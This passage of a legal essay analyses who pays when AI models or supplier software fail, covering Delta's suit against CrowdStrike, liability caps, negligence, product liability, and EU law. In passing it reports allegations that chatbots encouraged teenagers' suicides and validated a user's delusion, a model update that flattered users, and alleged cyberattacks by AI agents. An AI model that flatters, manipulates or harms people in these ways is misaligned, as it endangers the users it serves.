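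CrowdStrike has a plausible defence. In its preliminary review of July 2024, it explained that an automated checker had passed the file because of a bug. A jury might decide that a company with a checking system, even a defective one, took at least slight care. Delta would reply that the checker never ran the file on a real computer and was no substitute for doing so.

Gross negligence is both a separate tort claim for Delta and the exception that would remove the contract's limits on liability. Delta's contract claim alleges that CrowdStrike broke its promises intentionally or with gross negligence. So even if an appeals court threw out the tort claim under the economic loss rule, Delta could still try to remove the cap through its contract claim.

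No court has yet ruled on that question, as far as public reports show. After the ruling the case moved into discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. In early 2026 Computer Weekly described the case as still ongoing. On the day Delta sued, CrowdStrike filed its own case in federal court, asking for a declaration that it was not grossly negligent and that its liability is limited. Konnath (2024) reported in *Delta Rips 'Transparent' CrowdStrike Bid To Duck Liability* that Delta asked the federal court to reject that case as a "transparent attempt" to avoid the state one. A federal judge has dismissed separate suits by passengers and by CrowdStrike's shareholders.

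### Delta's part in its own losses

Even without a cap, Delta might not recover $500 million. CrowdStrike argues that Delta prolonged the disruption by relying on outdated systems and refusing help, and calls Delta "an outlier" among airlines.

The comparison with other airlines partly supports this. Jones, a reporter for The Register, notes that American and United were close to normal within three days, while Delta took five. By the fourth day, neither rival was cancelling more than 100 flights, but Delta was still cancelling more than 1,000. CrowdStrike also quotes a Delta executive's message turning down its help, which said "We are good for now". Delta says the offers came too late.

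Delta says its recovery was slower because about 60% of its most important systems ran on Windows and it had to reset some 40,000 servers by hand. Its crew-tracking system then lacked the data it needed to match pilots and cabin staff to flights. The backups also ran on Windows, so they crashed along with the main systems. A deployer whose backup model makes the same errors as its main model has a similar weakness.

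The US transport department classified the cancellations as "controllable" by the airline. This affects what Delta owes its passengers but does not determine how Delta and CrowdStrike should divide the loss.

In a contract case, Georgia law requires the injured party to take reasonable steps to limit its loss. Suppose Delta lost $100 million on each of the five days. If a jury found that reasonable steps would have restored normal service after three days, the recoverable loss would fall from $500 million to $300 million. In a negligence case, Georgia juries can reduce damages by the plaintiff's share of the fault, and a plaintiff who is at least half responsible gets nothing.

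Model providers could use the same defence against deployers. In June 2025, Intercom got Fin working again within 18 minutes by switching providers. A competitor that stayed offline for six hours because it had no spare provider would have to justify recovering losses from the other five hours and 42 minutes. The defence is weaker when the deployer couldn't easily have noticed the failure, for example if a chatbot gives some of a shop's customers the wrong return policy for weeks before the owner finds out.

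### Whether a model provider could lose its cap

Suppose a provider updates its model, and the new version sometimes confuses units of measurement. A company that uses the model in maintenance software it sells to factories loses $5 million in refunds and cancelled contracts, but its agreement with the provider caps damages at $200,000. Whether it can recover more depends on what the provider did before the release, what the provider told customers, and which country's law applies.

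**Gross negligence.** If the provider skipped one evaluation that would have caught the error, the deployer would probably still lose. Leading providers run many tests before a release, and a court could easily treat the others as at least slight care. Delta's argument works best when a cheap, routine test was certain to reveal the fault. Model errors are often intermittent. If the model confuses units in one relevant request out of 500, a test with 100 such requests has only an 18% chance of catching the problem, assuming that the errors are independent:

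1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

A provider that skipped all testing of the update would be in a much worse position.

The deployer's case is also stronger if the provider ran the evaluation, saw the error and released the model anyway. Discovery, or its equivalent in arbitration, might produce emails showing that the provider knew about the danger. But providers often have to weigh conflicting results, as OpenAI did before releasing the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. Releasing it was a mistake, but probably not gross negligence. Ignoring a clear finding that a model often gave dangerous measurements would be much harder to defend.

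A provider that followed good industry practice would almost certainly defeat a claim of gross negligence. It could still be liable for ordinary negligence, since courts sometimes find that a whole industry has been careless. In that case the cap would usually still apply, so the deployer would get $200,000 at most.

Anthropic's terms, unlike OpenAI's and CrowdStrike's, make no exception for gross negligence, so a US customer would have to rely on California law. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), California's highest court held that an agreement releasing someone from liability for future gross negligence is generally unenforceable. That case concerned the death of a child at a summer camp, and it is less clear how far the ruling applies to a cap between two businesses that leaves the customer with some compensation.

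Courts generally won't let a company use a cap to escape liability for its own fraud. Providers publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and their results, so they make many specific statements that a deployer can check. A provider that skipped the units test but published a passing score would probably lose its cap. So would one that failed the test and knowingly reported a pass, if the deployer relied on the report. If the provider said nothing, the deployer would have to show that the provider had a duty to speak. Ellerbe dismissed Delta's claim about omissions, among others. A provider that followed industry practice and described its tests accurately has committed no fraud, even if the tests missed the error.

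A computer trespass claim, which rests on a duty independent of the contract, helped Delta but would rarely help a deployer. Falcon runs on the customer's computers, but a foundation model usually runs on the provider's, so the provider can change it without accessing the deployer's systems. A coding agent installed on the deployer's machines might be different if the provider updated it against the deployer's settings. Skipping or ignoring an evaluation of a remotely hosted model would not by itself amount to trespass.

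California's highest court ruled in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury to another party. However, a contract can limit damages for a breach that violates no legal duty outside the contract, even if the breach was deliberate. A deployer that can show only that the provider broke the contract therefore remains subject to the contract's cap on damages.

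US courts can refuse to enforce a term as **unconscionable** if the bargaining was unfair and the term is extremely one-sided. They rarely do this for businesses. A small deployer that couldn't negotiate has a better argument than Delta would, but a cap of one year's fees is common in software contracts, so it is hard to portray as extreme. Courts judge the term as it stood when the parties agreed to it, so the provider's later decision to skip or ignore an evaluation makes little difference.

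In the UK, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires a limit on liability in a supplier's standard terms to be reasonable. Courts consider bargaining power, the supplier's resources and whether it could have insured against the loss. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd*, faulty software overstated the council's population, so the council set a local tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. The supplier had capped its liability at £100,000 despite having £50 million of insurance, and the English courts rejected the cap in the 1990s. But in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a software supplier's limits because two experienced businesses had negotiated the contract.

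Whether a cap is reasonable also depends on the circumstances when the parties signed. A provider could therefore keep a reasonable cap even if it later ignored a bad test result. It could also lose an unreasonable cap when all it did was skip a test. A provider that met industry practice would often not need a cap, because the deployer would struggle to show that the provider had broken any duty.

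**Germany.** German courts review standard terms between businesses more strictly. A supplier generally cannot use them to cap its liability for gross negligence. If it breaches an essential duty through ordinary negligence, it must usually still pay for the foreseeable losses typical of that kind of contract. Courts strike out a clause that goes too far instead of narrowing it, and the ordinary law, which has no cap, then applies. The maintenance software company could therefore recover far more than $200,000 if the provider carelessly skipped an essential test, and its case would be stronger if the provider had run the test and ignored the result. A provider that took all the care the law required would not owe contractual damages. Individually negotiated terms are largely exempt from this review, so a large deployer can lose some legal protection by negotiating its cap.

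Businesses are usually free to choose the governing law, so Anthropic's choice of Irish law would normally prevent the German rules from applying. A British deployer could invoke the 1977 Act only if it persuaded a court that the provider had chosen Irish law mainly to evade the Act. Irish law has no equally broad reasonableness test for service contracts between businesses.

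## When an injured person sues the model provider

A liability cap does not bind someone who never agreed to it. Suppose an update makes a model confuse units of measurement, and a medication app built on the model tells a patient to take a dangerous dose. The provider's contract with the app's maker may cap the provider's liability at a year's fees, but the provider cannot use that cap to limit the patient's claim.

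Courts once rejected suits against a manufacturer by injured people who had not bought anything from it. In the US that changed with *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916). A wheel on MacPherson's car broke, and New York's highest court let him sue Buick even though he had bought the car from a dealer. Another company had made the wheel, but the court held that Buick should have inspected it. The court left open whether a driver could also sue the wheel's maker, whose position is much like a model provider's.

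Some injured people do have a contract with the provider. Anyone who uses ChatGPT directly has accepted OpenAI's terms, and some deployers pass their provider's terms on to their own customers. Even then, courts are less willing to enforce a limit on damages for bodily injury than a limit on lost profits. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, treats a limit on bodily injury damages as presumptively unconscionable for consumer goods. Courts have not settled how far the code covers software.

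### Proving negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan calls ordinary negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. The injured person would have to show that the provider owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

Duty is usually easy to establish when someone suffers bodily injury, because companies owe a general duty not to create unreasonable physical risks. For financial or emotional harm, negligence law recognises a duty only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the examples of a carelessly built sales agent that defrauds a consumer and a chatbot that draws a child into sexual conversations, causing severe distress. A human who did either could be liable, but a model is not a legal person, and under current doctrine its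 developer would owe no duty in either case.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the developer's duty to cover model behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. That would be new law, and it would do little for most end customers after an upstream failure, because an outage or a wrong price does not resemble a crime.

Breach means falling short of reasonable care. The patient has no cap to escape, so ordinary carelessness is enough, and there is no need to prove the gross negligence that Delta alleges against CrowdStrike. American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a drifting barge. Skipping a precaution is careless if

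B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it would reduce the chance of harm, and L is the size of the harm. Suppose a test of unit conversion costs $20,000 and would cut the chance of a $5 million injury by one percentage point at each medication app that uses the model. For one app, the expected saving is $50,000. For 40 apps it is $2 million. A precaution at the provider protects the customers of every deployer, so a court can reasonably expect more of the provider than of any single app maker.

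The test also has to be large enough to catch the error. If a model confuses units in one relevant request out of 500, a test with 1,500 such requests has a 95% chance of finding the error. A jury might well think that running this many automated requests before a release is a reasonable precaution.

The patient needs the provider's internal documents, and probably an expert witness, to prove what the provider did or failed to do. Ramakrishnan worries that this expense lowers settlements and discourages some people from suing. The article proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", which would allow a jury to infer carelessness from a model's clearly flawed behaviour alone. In a stronger version, the developer would then have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Courts already allow a similar inference in some accidents, such as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto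 a passer-by.

Causation may be harder to prove. Models usually answer with some randomness, so repeating the patient's question may not reproduce the mistake. If the app kept a record, the patient can show what the model wrote, but must still show that the careless update made the difference. Suppose the old version made this error once in 10,000 requests and the new version makes it once in 500. The probability that the update caused a given error is

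(1/500 − 1/10,000) ÷ (1/500) = 95%

A civil claimant generally has to show a probability of more than 50% that the defendant's failure caused the injury. If a model update raised the error rate only from two requests in 1,000 to three, one in three errors would be due to the update. The probability that the update caused a patient's injury would then be about 33%, and the patient would need other evidence.

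### Whether a model is a product

If the model counts as a product, the patient can also bring a product liability claim. Under strict liability, the patient must prove a defect but not carelessness. Ramakrishnan writes that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

Courts have been especially reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what to eat. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable for the book's contents. But it distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software might resemble the charts when it fails to give the result it was designed to give. A dosage calculator fits that description fairly well, while a chatbot that discusses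 medicine among many other subjects is closer to the encyclopedia.

US law recognises three kinds of product defect. One is a manufacturing defect, in which a unit departs from its design. Model errors seldom fit this definition, because the developer usually intended to release the model it released. The bugs that corrupted Claude's answers in 2025 come closer, because they made the service depart from Anthropic's design.

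A design defect affects every copy. Some courts ask whether the product was less safe than consumers would expect, while others ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. Proving that such an alternative existed is often the most expensive part of the case. After a bad update, the previous version of the same model may give the patient an unusually good example. If that version handled units correctly, the provider can't easily argue that a safer design was impossible, though it may show that the new version was safer in other ways.

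The third kind is a missing or inadequate warning. A company that supplies other businesses can often meet its duty to warn by warning those businesses instead of the final users. Providers already tell deployers that models make mistakes, and Anthropic requires deployers to pass on a warning about factual statements. A general warning like this may not be enough if the provider knew that this version of the model confused milligrams with micrograms.

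Design and warning claims resemble negligence more than the term "strict liability" implies, because many courts decide them by asking what a reasonable manufacturer would have done.

### Sound parts in dangerous products

The component-parts rule protects a company that makes a sound, general-purpose part when another company builds it into a dangerous product. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), California's highest court rejected claims against the makers of pumps and valves for warships. The asbestos that harmed the victim came from other companies' materials. As Ramakrishnan notes, the court doubted that manufacturers could insure against the unknown hazards of every product someone might use with theirs.

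The rule has two limits. The maker is liable if the part itself was defective and the defect caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the finished product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

In the medication app, the rule would protect the provider if the app removed the units from a prescription before sending the numbers to the model, because the model would have worked correctly with the information it received. The rule would not protect the provider if the prescription clearly stated micrograms and the model read them as milligrams. If the provider's engineers had helped design the dosing feature, the provider might be liable even if the model worked as intended.

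A defect is harder to define in a general-purpose model. A model that misreads one dosage in 500 is useful for drafting letters to patients but dangerous for choosing doses without supervision. The provider would argue that the model was sound and the deployer used it for the wrong task. That argument is weaker if the provider advertised the model for medical use.

Federal maritime law gives component makers less protection. In *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must warn users if its product requires another part, it has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to think users will realise this. Few model providers require deployers to add a specific component, so even this rule would seldom make them responsible for a deployer's mistake.

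### The argument over strict liability

Many scholars would hold AI developers liable without proof of carelessness, partly because an injured person would struggle to obtain that proof. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), which concerned an exploding bottle, the California judge Roger Traynor argued that an injured person can seldom identify what went wrong in a factory. An injured patient knows even less about how a provider trained and tested a model.

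Another reason is that under negligence, the victim bears the cost of any harm that remains after the developer has taken reasonable care, even if the developer profits from the activity. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English court held that the owner of a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it does. If the owner does not earn enough from the machine to pay for that damage, the judge wrote, the public is better off without it.

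Ramakrishnan objects that developers capture only part of the benefit of their models. Suppose a feature that answers questions about medicines is worth $10 million to society. The developer earns $1 million of that, and the feature causes $2 million of harm that reasonable care could not prevent. Under strict liability, the developer loses $1 million on the feature and withdraws it, although keeping it would leave society $8 million better off. Under negligence, the developer keeps the feature and the victims bear the $2 million.

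Ramakrishnan cites Steven Shavell and Gabriel Weil, supporters of strict liability who answer that developers should pay for the harm and the government should subsidise activities that benefit others. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the decision about a particular feature. A $5 million grant to the whole company would still leave the medicine feature losing $1 million. Only a subsidy tied to that feature would save it, and a government could hardly administer a separate subsidy for each of a model's uses.

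The article's other examples concern people who misuse or badly adapt a sound model. In one, a coding tutor teaches a beginner, who then robs a cryptocurrency wallet. In another, a university carelessly adapts a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Strict liability for every such injury would make the original developer pay for choices it did not make and could not easily foresee or insure against.

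A narrower proposal would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Courts have generally applied strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to the people who carry them out rather than to companies that sell them dangerous products. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), for example, Oregon's highest court refused to extend it to a gun manufacturer.

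Ramakrishnan's case is strongest where a model does something useful that occasionally causes harm, and weaker for upstream failures. Nobody benefits from a model that confuses units, so making the provider pay for that error gives it little reason to withdraw anything valuable. Ramakrishnan partly accepts this, writing that liability without proof of fault may be plausible when a medical chatbot clearly malfunctions. Under the proposed malfunction doctrine, the two sides would often reach the same result in such cases, but they would still disagree about a chatbot whose reasonable diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

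### Garcia and the claim against Google

The most important AI ruling on an upstream supplier is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google. On 21 May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case proceed past a motion to dismiss.

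Google had not distributed the app. The app's founders had worked at Google on an earlier language model, LaMDA, which Google declined to release to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in 2021 to start Character Technologies. Google later supplied the company with cloud computing. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal that included a licence to Character Technologies' model and brought the founders back to Google.

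Garcia argued that Google was liable as a component maker. The court held that using technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, would not have been enough on its own. But Garcia also alleged that the app's underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google" and that the product could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. The court accepted that this might amount to substantial participation in integrating Google's models into the app. It contrasted this with a 2006 case in which a company had worked with the carmaker Saturn to design car seats, but was not involved enough to meet that standard.

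An ordinary model provider does much less for a deployer than Google allegedly did for Character Technologies. It answers requests over an API, often without knowing what the product is. Garcia's theory would fit better where a provider builds a custom model for one deployer and helps integrate it into the product.

The court also let Garcia claim that Google had aided and abetted the app maker's wrongdoing. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia relied on internal Google research into LaMDA's dangers and on the services Google had tailored to Character Technologies. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a similar claim about services Twitter had offered to everyone. A model provider that offers its customers a standard API looks more like Twitter than like Google in Garcia's case.

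The court treated the app as a product where the alleged harm came from design choices, such as failing to check users' ages, but not where it came from ideas or expressions within the app. It also held that the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output, but the judge was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage.

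Only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A Google spokesperson told the outlet that Google had not created the app "or any component part of it". No jury will decide whether that is true in Garcia's case, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related suits. The ruling therefore remains one trial judge's view of untested allegations.

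### Claims against OpenAI and Workday

Most of the claims against OpenAI concern ChatGPT, for which OpenAI makes both the model and the product. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in California on 26 August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Seven more suits followed in California on 6 November. Ramakrishnan's article, which covers events up to late July 2026, cites the complaints in these cases but no rulings.

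Another California suit is closer to the situation of an injured person who has no contract with any of the companies involved. In December 2025 First County Bank, acting for the estate of a woman whose son had killed her, alleged that ChatGPT had validated the son's delusion that she was plotting against him. OpenAI may be able to cite its terms of use against a user, but the mother was not the user in those conversations. If courts decide that ChatGPT is a product or that OpenAI owed people like her a duty of care, an end customer injured through a deployer's app could rely on the same reasoning. Those cases will not settle how the component-parts rule applies, because they involve no deployer separate from the model provider.

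California sued the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the case as a test of whether a provider's safeguards were adequate. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards needed to protect the public, and made misleading statements about safety. The suit followed several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents, including one on Hugging Face in July 2026. The allegations are only weeks old. The plaintiff is the state, not an injured person, but evidence from the case could help people who sue later.

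*Mobley v. Workday* shows how a supplier can be liable under civil rights law instead of tort. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software screened him out of more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disabilities. Employers decide whom to hire, but on 12 July 2024 a federal court in California let Mobley pursue the claim that Workday had acted as their agent, as Blycha and colleagues note. The judge reasoned that employers had allegedly handed Workday part of their traditional task of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

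The agency theory fits a company that sells a finished hiring tool. The judge distinguished Workday's alleged role from a simple tool such as a spreadsheet, which an employer can also use to sort applicants. The provider of a general model that is used to rank résumés falls somewhere between the two. Its model may produce the ranking, but the deployer usually writes the criteria, and the provider may not know the model is being used for hiring.

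### Claims over CrowdStrike and MOVEit

Airline passengers stranded by the CrowdStrike outage had no contract with CrowdStrike, so they sued it for negligence and public nuisance. They wanted compensation for losses including hotels, new flights and missed work. One also reported anxiety, chest pains and headaches. On 18 June 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed the case, *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike, Inc.* (2025), because of the Airline Deregulation Act, a federal law that prevents states from enforcing their own rules, including tort law, on matters related to airlines' prices, routes or services.

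The passengers replied that CrowdStrike sells security software to many industries and is not an airline. The court held that this did not matter, because the claims concerned delayed flights, rebooking and other airline services. It also reasoned that liability would push security companies to change their practices for airlines and charge them more. In most industries, supporters of liability would see those effects as reasons to impose it.

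In *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike, Incorporated* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of the passengers' suit without giving reasons. The passengers then asked all of the circuit's judges to reconsider (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*).

The case is a weak precedent for model providers outside aviation. The trial court never decided whether CrowdStrike owed its customers' customers a duty of care. The airline law would not apply to a shopper harmed by a faulty chatbot, but the economic loss rule would still be an obstacle if the claim were purely financial.

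Claims over MOVEit, a program for transferring files, have gone further. In May 2023 criminals exploited a flaw in the software and stole personal data from more than 2,000 organisations that used it or had contractors that did. Many of the people affected had never heard of MOVEit or its developer, Progress Software. They sued Progress and the organisations that had held their data, and a federal court in Massachusetts is handling the cases together.

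In the summer of 2025, the judge dismissed many of the claims but let key negligence claims proceed against Progress and four groups of businesses chosen as test cases (Dinzeo, 2025, *Progress, users beat some US claims in MOVEit case*). The ruling did not find any of them negligent, but it shows that a business can face a negligence claim over a flaw in its supplier's software, while the supplier faces one from people it never dealt with.

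Some downstream businesses have since settled. Cadence Bank agreed to pay $5.25 million and a family-owned Nebraska bank $2.4 million, according to Law360's *In re: MOVEit Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*. Bank of America and the accounting firm EY agreed to pay $2.5 million to nearly 200,000 people, or roughly $13 each before any legal fees. A deployer whose provider leaked data could face the same choice between settling early and waiting years for a court to decide how much the provider was at fault.

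### Who pays when several parties are at fault

If a jury finds that several parties caused an injury, it usually assigns each a percentage of the fault. In the medication app, the provider might be at fault for releasing the update without an adequate test, the deployer for failing to check doses against a safe range, and the patient for ignoring a clear on-screen warning. The model itself gets no share of the fault. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

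The percentages of fault matter most when one party can't pay. Under joint liability, the injured person can collect the others' shares from any defendant that can pay. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the injured person bears the loss if one is insolvent. Insolvency is a real possibility in AI, since Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026.

Suppose the patient suffers $10 million of harm, made up of $4 million in medical costs and lost earnings and $6 million for pain and suffering. The jury puts 60% of the fault on the deployer, 30% on the provider and 10% on the patient. The deployer has no money or insurance. What the patient can collect from the provider on a negligence claim depends on the state:

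| Rule | Example | Provider pays |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability only | Florida | $3 million |
| Joint liability only for a defendant more than 50% at fault | Texas | $3 million |
| Joint liability for financial losses, several for pain and suffering | California | $5.4 million |
| Full joint liability | A minority of states | $9 million |
| No recovery for a claimant who was at all careless | Virginia | Nothing |

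The California figure is the full $4 million for financial losses less the patient's 10%, or $3.6 million, plus 30% of the $6 million for pain and suffering. A California appeals court held in *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle Corp.* (1997) that companies in the chain of distribution remain jointly liable for all of the harm when a single defective product caused it. If a court in a product liability claim treated the medication app as such a product and the model as its defective component, the provider might owe $9 million in California too. Whether a model counts as a product can therefore change what the provider owes by millions of dollars, even when the provider was plainly careless.

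Under several liability, a provider benefits if the jury blames a deployer that can't pay. In a state with full joint liability, blaming the deployer doesn't reduce what the patient can collect from the provider, which can only try to recover the deployer's share from the deployer. Providers there have more reason to check that deployers working in medicine carry enough insurance.

These percentages will often be rough, especially once a deployer has adapted the model, but a jury must still choose a number. A Florida jury can also assign fault to a company the patient has not sued, which reduces what the defendants owe.

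### Bills that would change the rules

Several proposals in Congress would replace parts of this state law. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let injured people sue AI developers in federal court. It would treat AI systems as products, so developers could no longer argue that a model is only a service. As introduced, it would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit developers' liability, which could affect deployers' claims as well as patients'.

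Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposed TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would require developers to "prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users", according to a law firm's summary that Ramakrishnan quotes. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would enforce this duty through rules. The quoted wording covers users, so a bystander such as the mother in the First County Bank case might gain little from it.

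The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield AI developers from some lawsuits when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their AI to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish specified information about the model. A patient injured because a doctor relied on a model's faulty dosage might then have a claim only against the doctor.

None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and a member would have to reintroduce it.

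States have moved faster, though mostly on narrower questions. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. They can still dispute causation or blame another company. A second California law lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Michigan's Senate Bill 760 would give children harmed by such chatbots a similar right, with punitive damages. The two chatbot measures apply mainly to the company that runs the chatbot, which is often a deployer, and would leave the component-parts rule in place for the model's provider.

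## European rules that make software and component makers strictly liable

US courts are still deciding whether an AI model counts as a product, but European legislators have mostly settled the question. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, includes software among the products whose makers are strictly liable, so an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. It replaces a 1985 directive that did not mention software.

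The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) opens with recitals, which help courts interpret it. They count software used over the internet as a product and treat AI developers as manufacturers, so a model offered through an API should also count as a product. When a company builds the model into a medication app, the app maker is the manufacturer of the finished product and the model provider is the manufacturer of a component. Both can be liable to an injured patient.

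Providers still have one argument against this, because the recitals also exclude "information", such as the content of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours. The correct time was two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A provider could argue that a chatbot's wrong dose is information too. The patient would reply that software can cause damage "through its execution", in the recitals' words, and that a model computes each answer afresh. As in the US, that reply is stronger for a dosage calculator than for a general chatbot.

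### When and where the rules apply

The directive applies to products placed on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but a correction in May 2026 moved the date by a day. The 1985 rules still cover older products, so a model released in June 2026 stays under them unless an update changes it enough to count legally as a new product. Providers replace their models often, so most models in use will probably come under the new rules within a few years.

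EU countries must pass national laws to put the Product Liability Directive into effect. By about August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of all 27 countries by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve more had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), while Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December. At least four countries have therefore passed laws, and possibly more, since Reed Smith expected the Netherlands and Slovakia to act in the autumn.

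In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company. Courts there must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the injured person may have a claim against the state for legislating late.

### Who can claim, and for what

Only a natural person, meaning a human being and not a company, has a right to compensation. Someone who legally takes over that right, such as an insurer that has paid the victim, can also sue, and so can a consumer group acting for several victims. The European Union's directive limits claims to a few types of damage:

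| Loss | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|
| Death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Medical costs and lost earnings that result from an injury | Yes |
| Pain and suffering | If national law allows it |
| Damage to private property, or property used both privately and for work | Yes, but not for the defective product itself |
| Damage to property used only for work | No |
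| Deleted or corrupted private data | Yes, for example the cost of recovering it |
| Deleted or corrupted data used for work, even partly | No |
| Leaked data or discrimination | No |
| Pure economic loss, such as lost sales or refunds | No |

Under the rule in the last row, the directive does not cover most upstream failures. Other laws, such as data protection law for a leak, may still provide a remedy for the losses it excludes.

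The directive makes small claims for private property and data more worthwhile. Januschewsky notes that victims no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage themselves. If a faulty AI agent deleted family photos from 10,000 people's computers and each paid €100 to recover them, a consumer group could claim €1 million on their behalf.

### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its foreseeable uses and misuses, and whether it can learn new behaviour after release. According to the recitals of the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

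Warnings help the manufacturer less than they might in the US. Under the recitals, a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe simply by listing everything that might go wrong. A provider's general statement that models make mistakes would therefore be a weak defence if its model often gave dangerous dosing advice.

It is harder to decide how much safety people can expect from a general-purpose model. Because models are known to make errors, a provider could argue that one misread dose in 500 falls within what the public expects. A patient who uses an app sold for managing medicines can reasonably expect far fewer errors. A court could therefore find the app defective but not the model alone, leaving the app maker to pay.

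A product is not defective merely because a better version exists, so a patient who proves that last month's model handled units correctly must still show that the new one was unsafe.

The recitals also allow a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Apps that use the same version of a model share a component, so the first patient to win a claim could make it much easier for patients who used other apps to win theirs. It is unclear whether courts will extend the idea of a production series to software.

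### Proving the case

The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Victims of AI errors rarely have the technical evidence to do this, so the European Union's directive helps them in two ways.

One is disclosure. Once the patient has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the company to hand over relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by redacting documents, but the company cannot refuse merely because its test results are confidential. It may also have to compile new documents from its records. This is a big change in countries where parties to a lawsuit have traditionally had few rights to see each other's files.

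The other is a set of presumptions. A court must presume that the product was defective if any of these is true:

- The company failed to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

The rule on obvious malfunctions resembles the "behavioral malfunction doctrine" that Ramakrishnan proposes for US law. The rule fits a model that reads micrograms as milligrams, which multiplies a dose by a thousand, but it fits less well when a model recommends a reasonable treatment that turns out badly.

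If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court also presumes causation. A patient who faces "excessive difficulties" because of technical complexity needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The recitals give the example of having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Finland and Sweden have drafted less demanding wording for this threshold, and Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows that. In every country, the company can try to rebut the court's presumptions.

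Strict liability also removes a problem in negligence cases, where a patient may be unable to show that a careless update caused an error the old version sometimes made too. Under the directive, if the court finds the new version defective because it misreads doses, the patient only has to link the injury to a misread dose.

### Updates after sale

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. That defence fails if the defect came from software or an update within the manufacturer's control, or from a missing safety update that was within its control to provide. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. A provider that hosts its own model can change it at any time, so it remains responsible for bad updates and for failing to fix known dangers.

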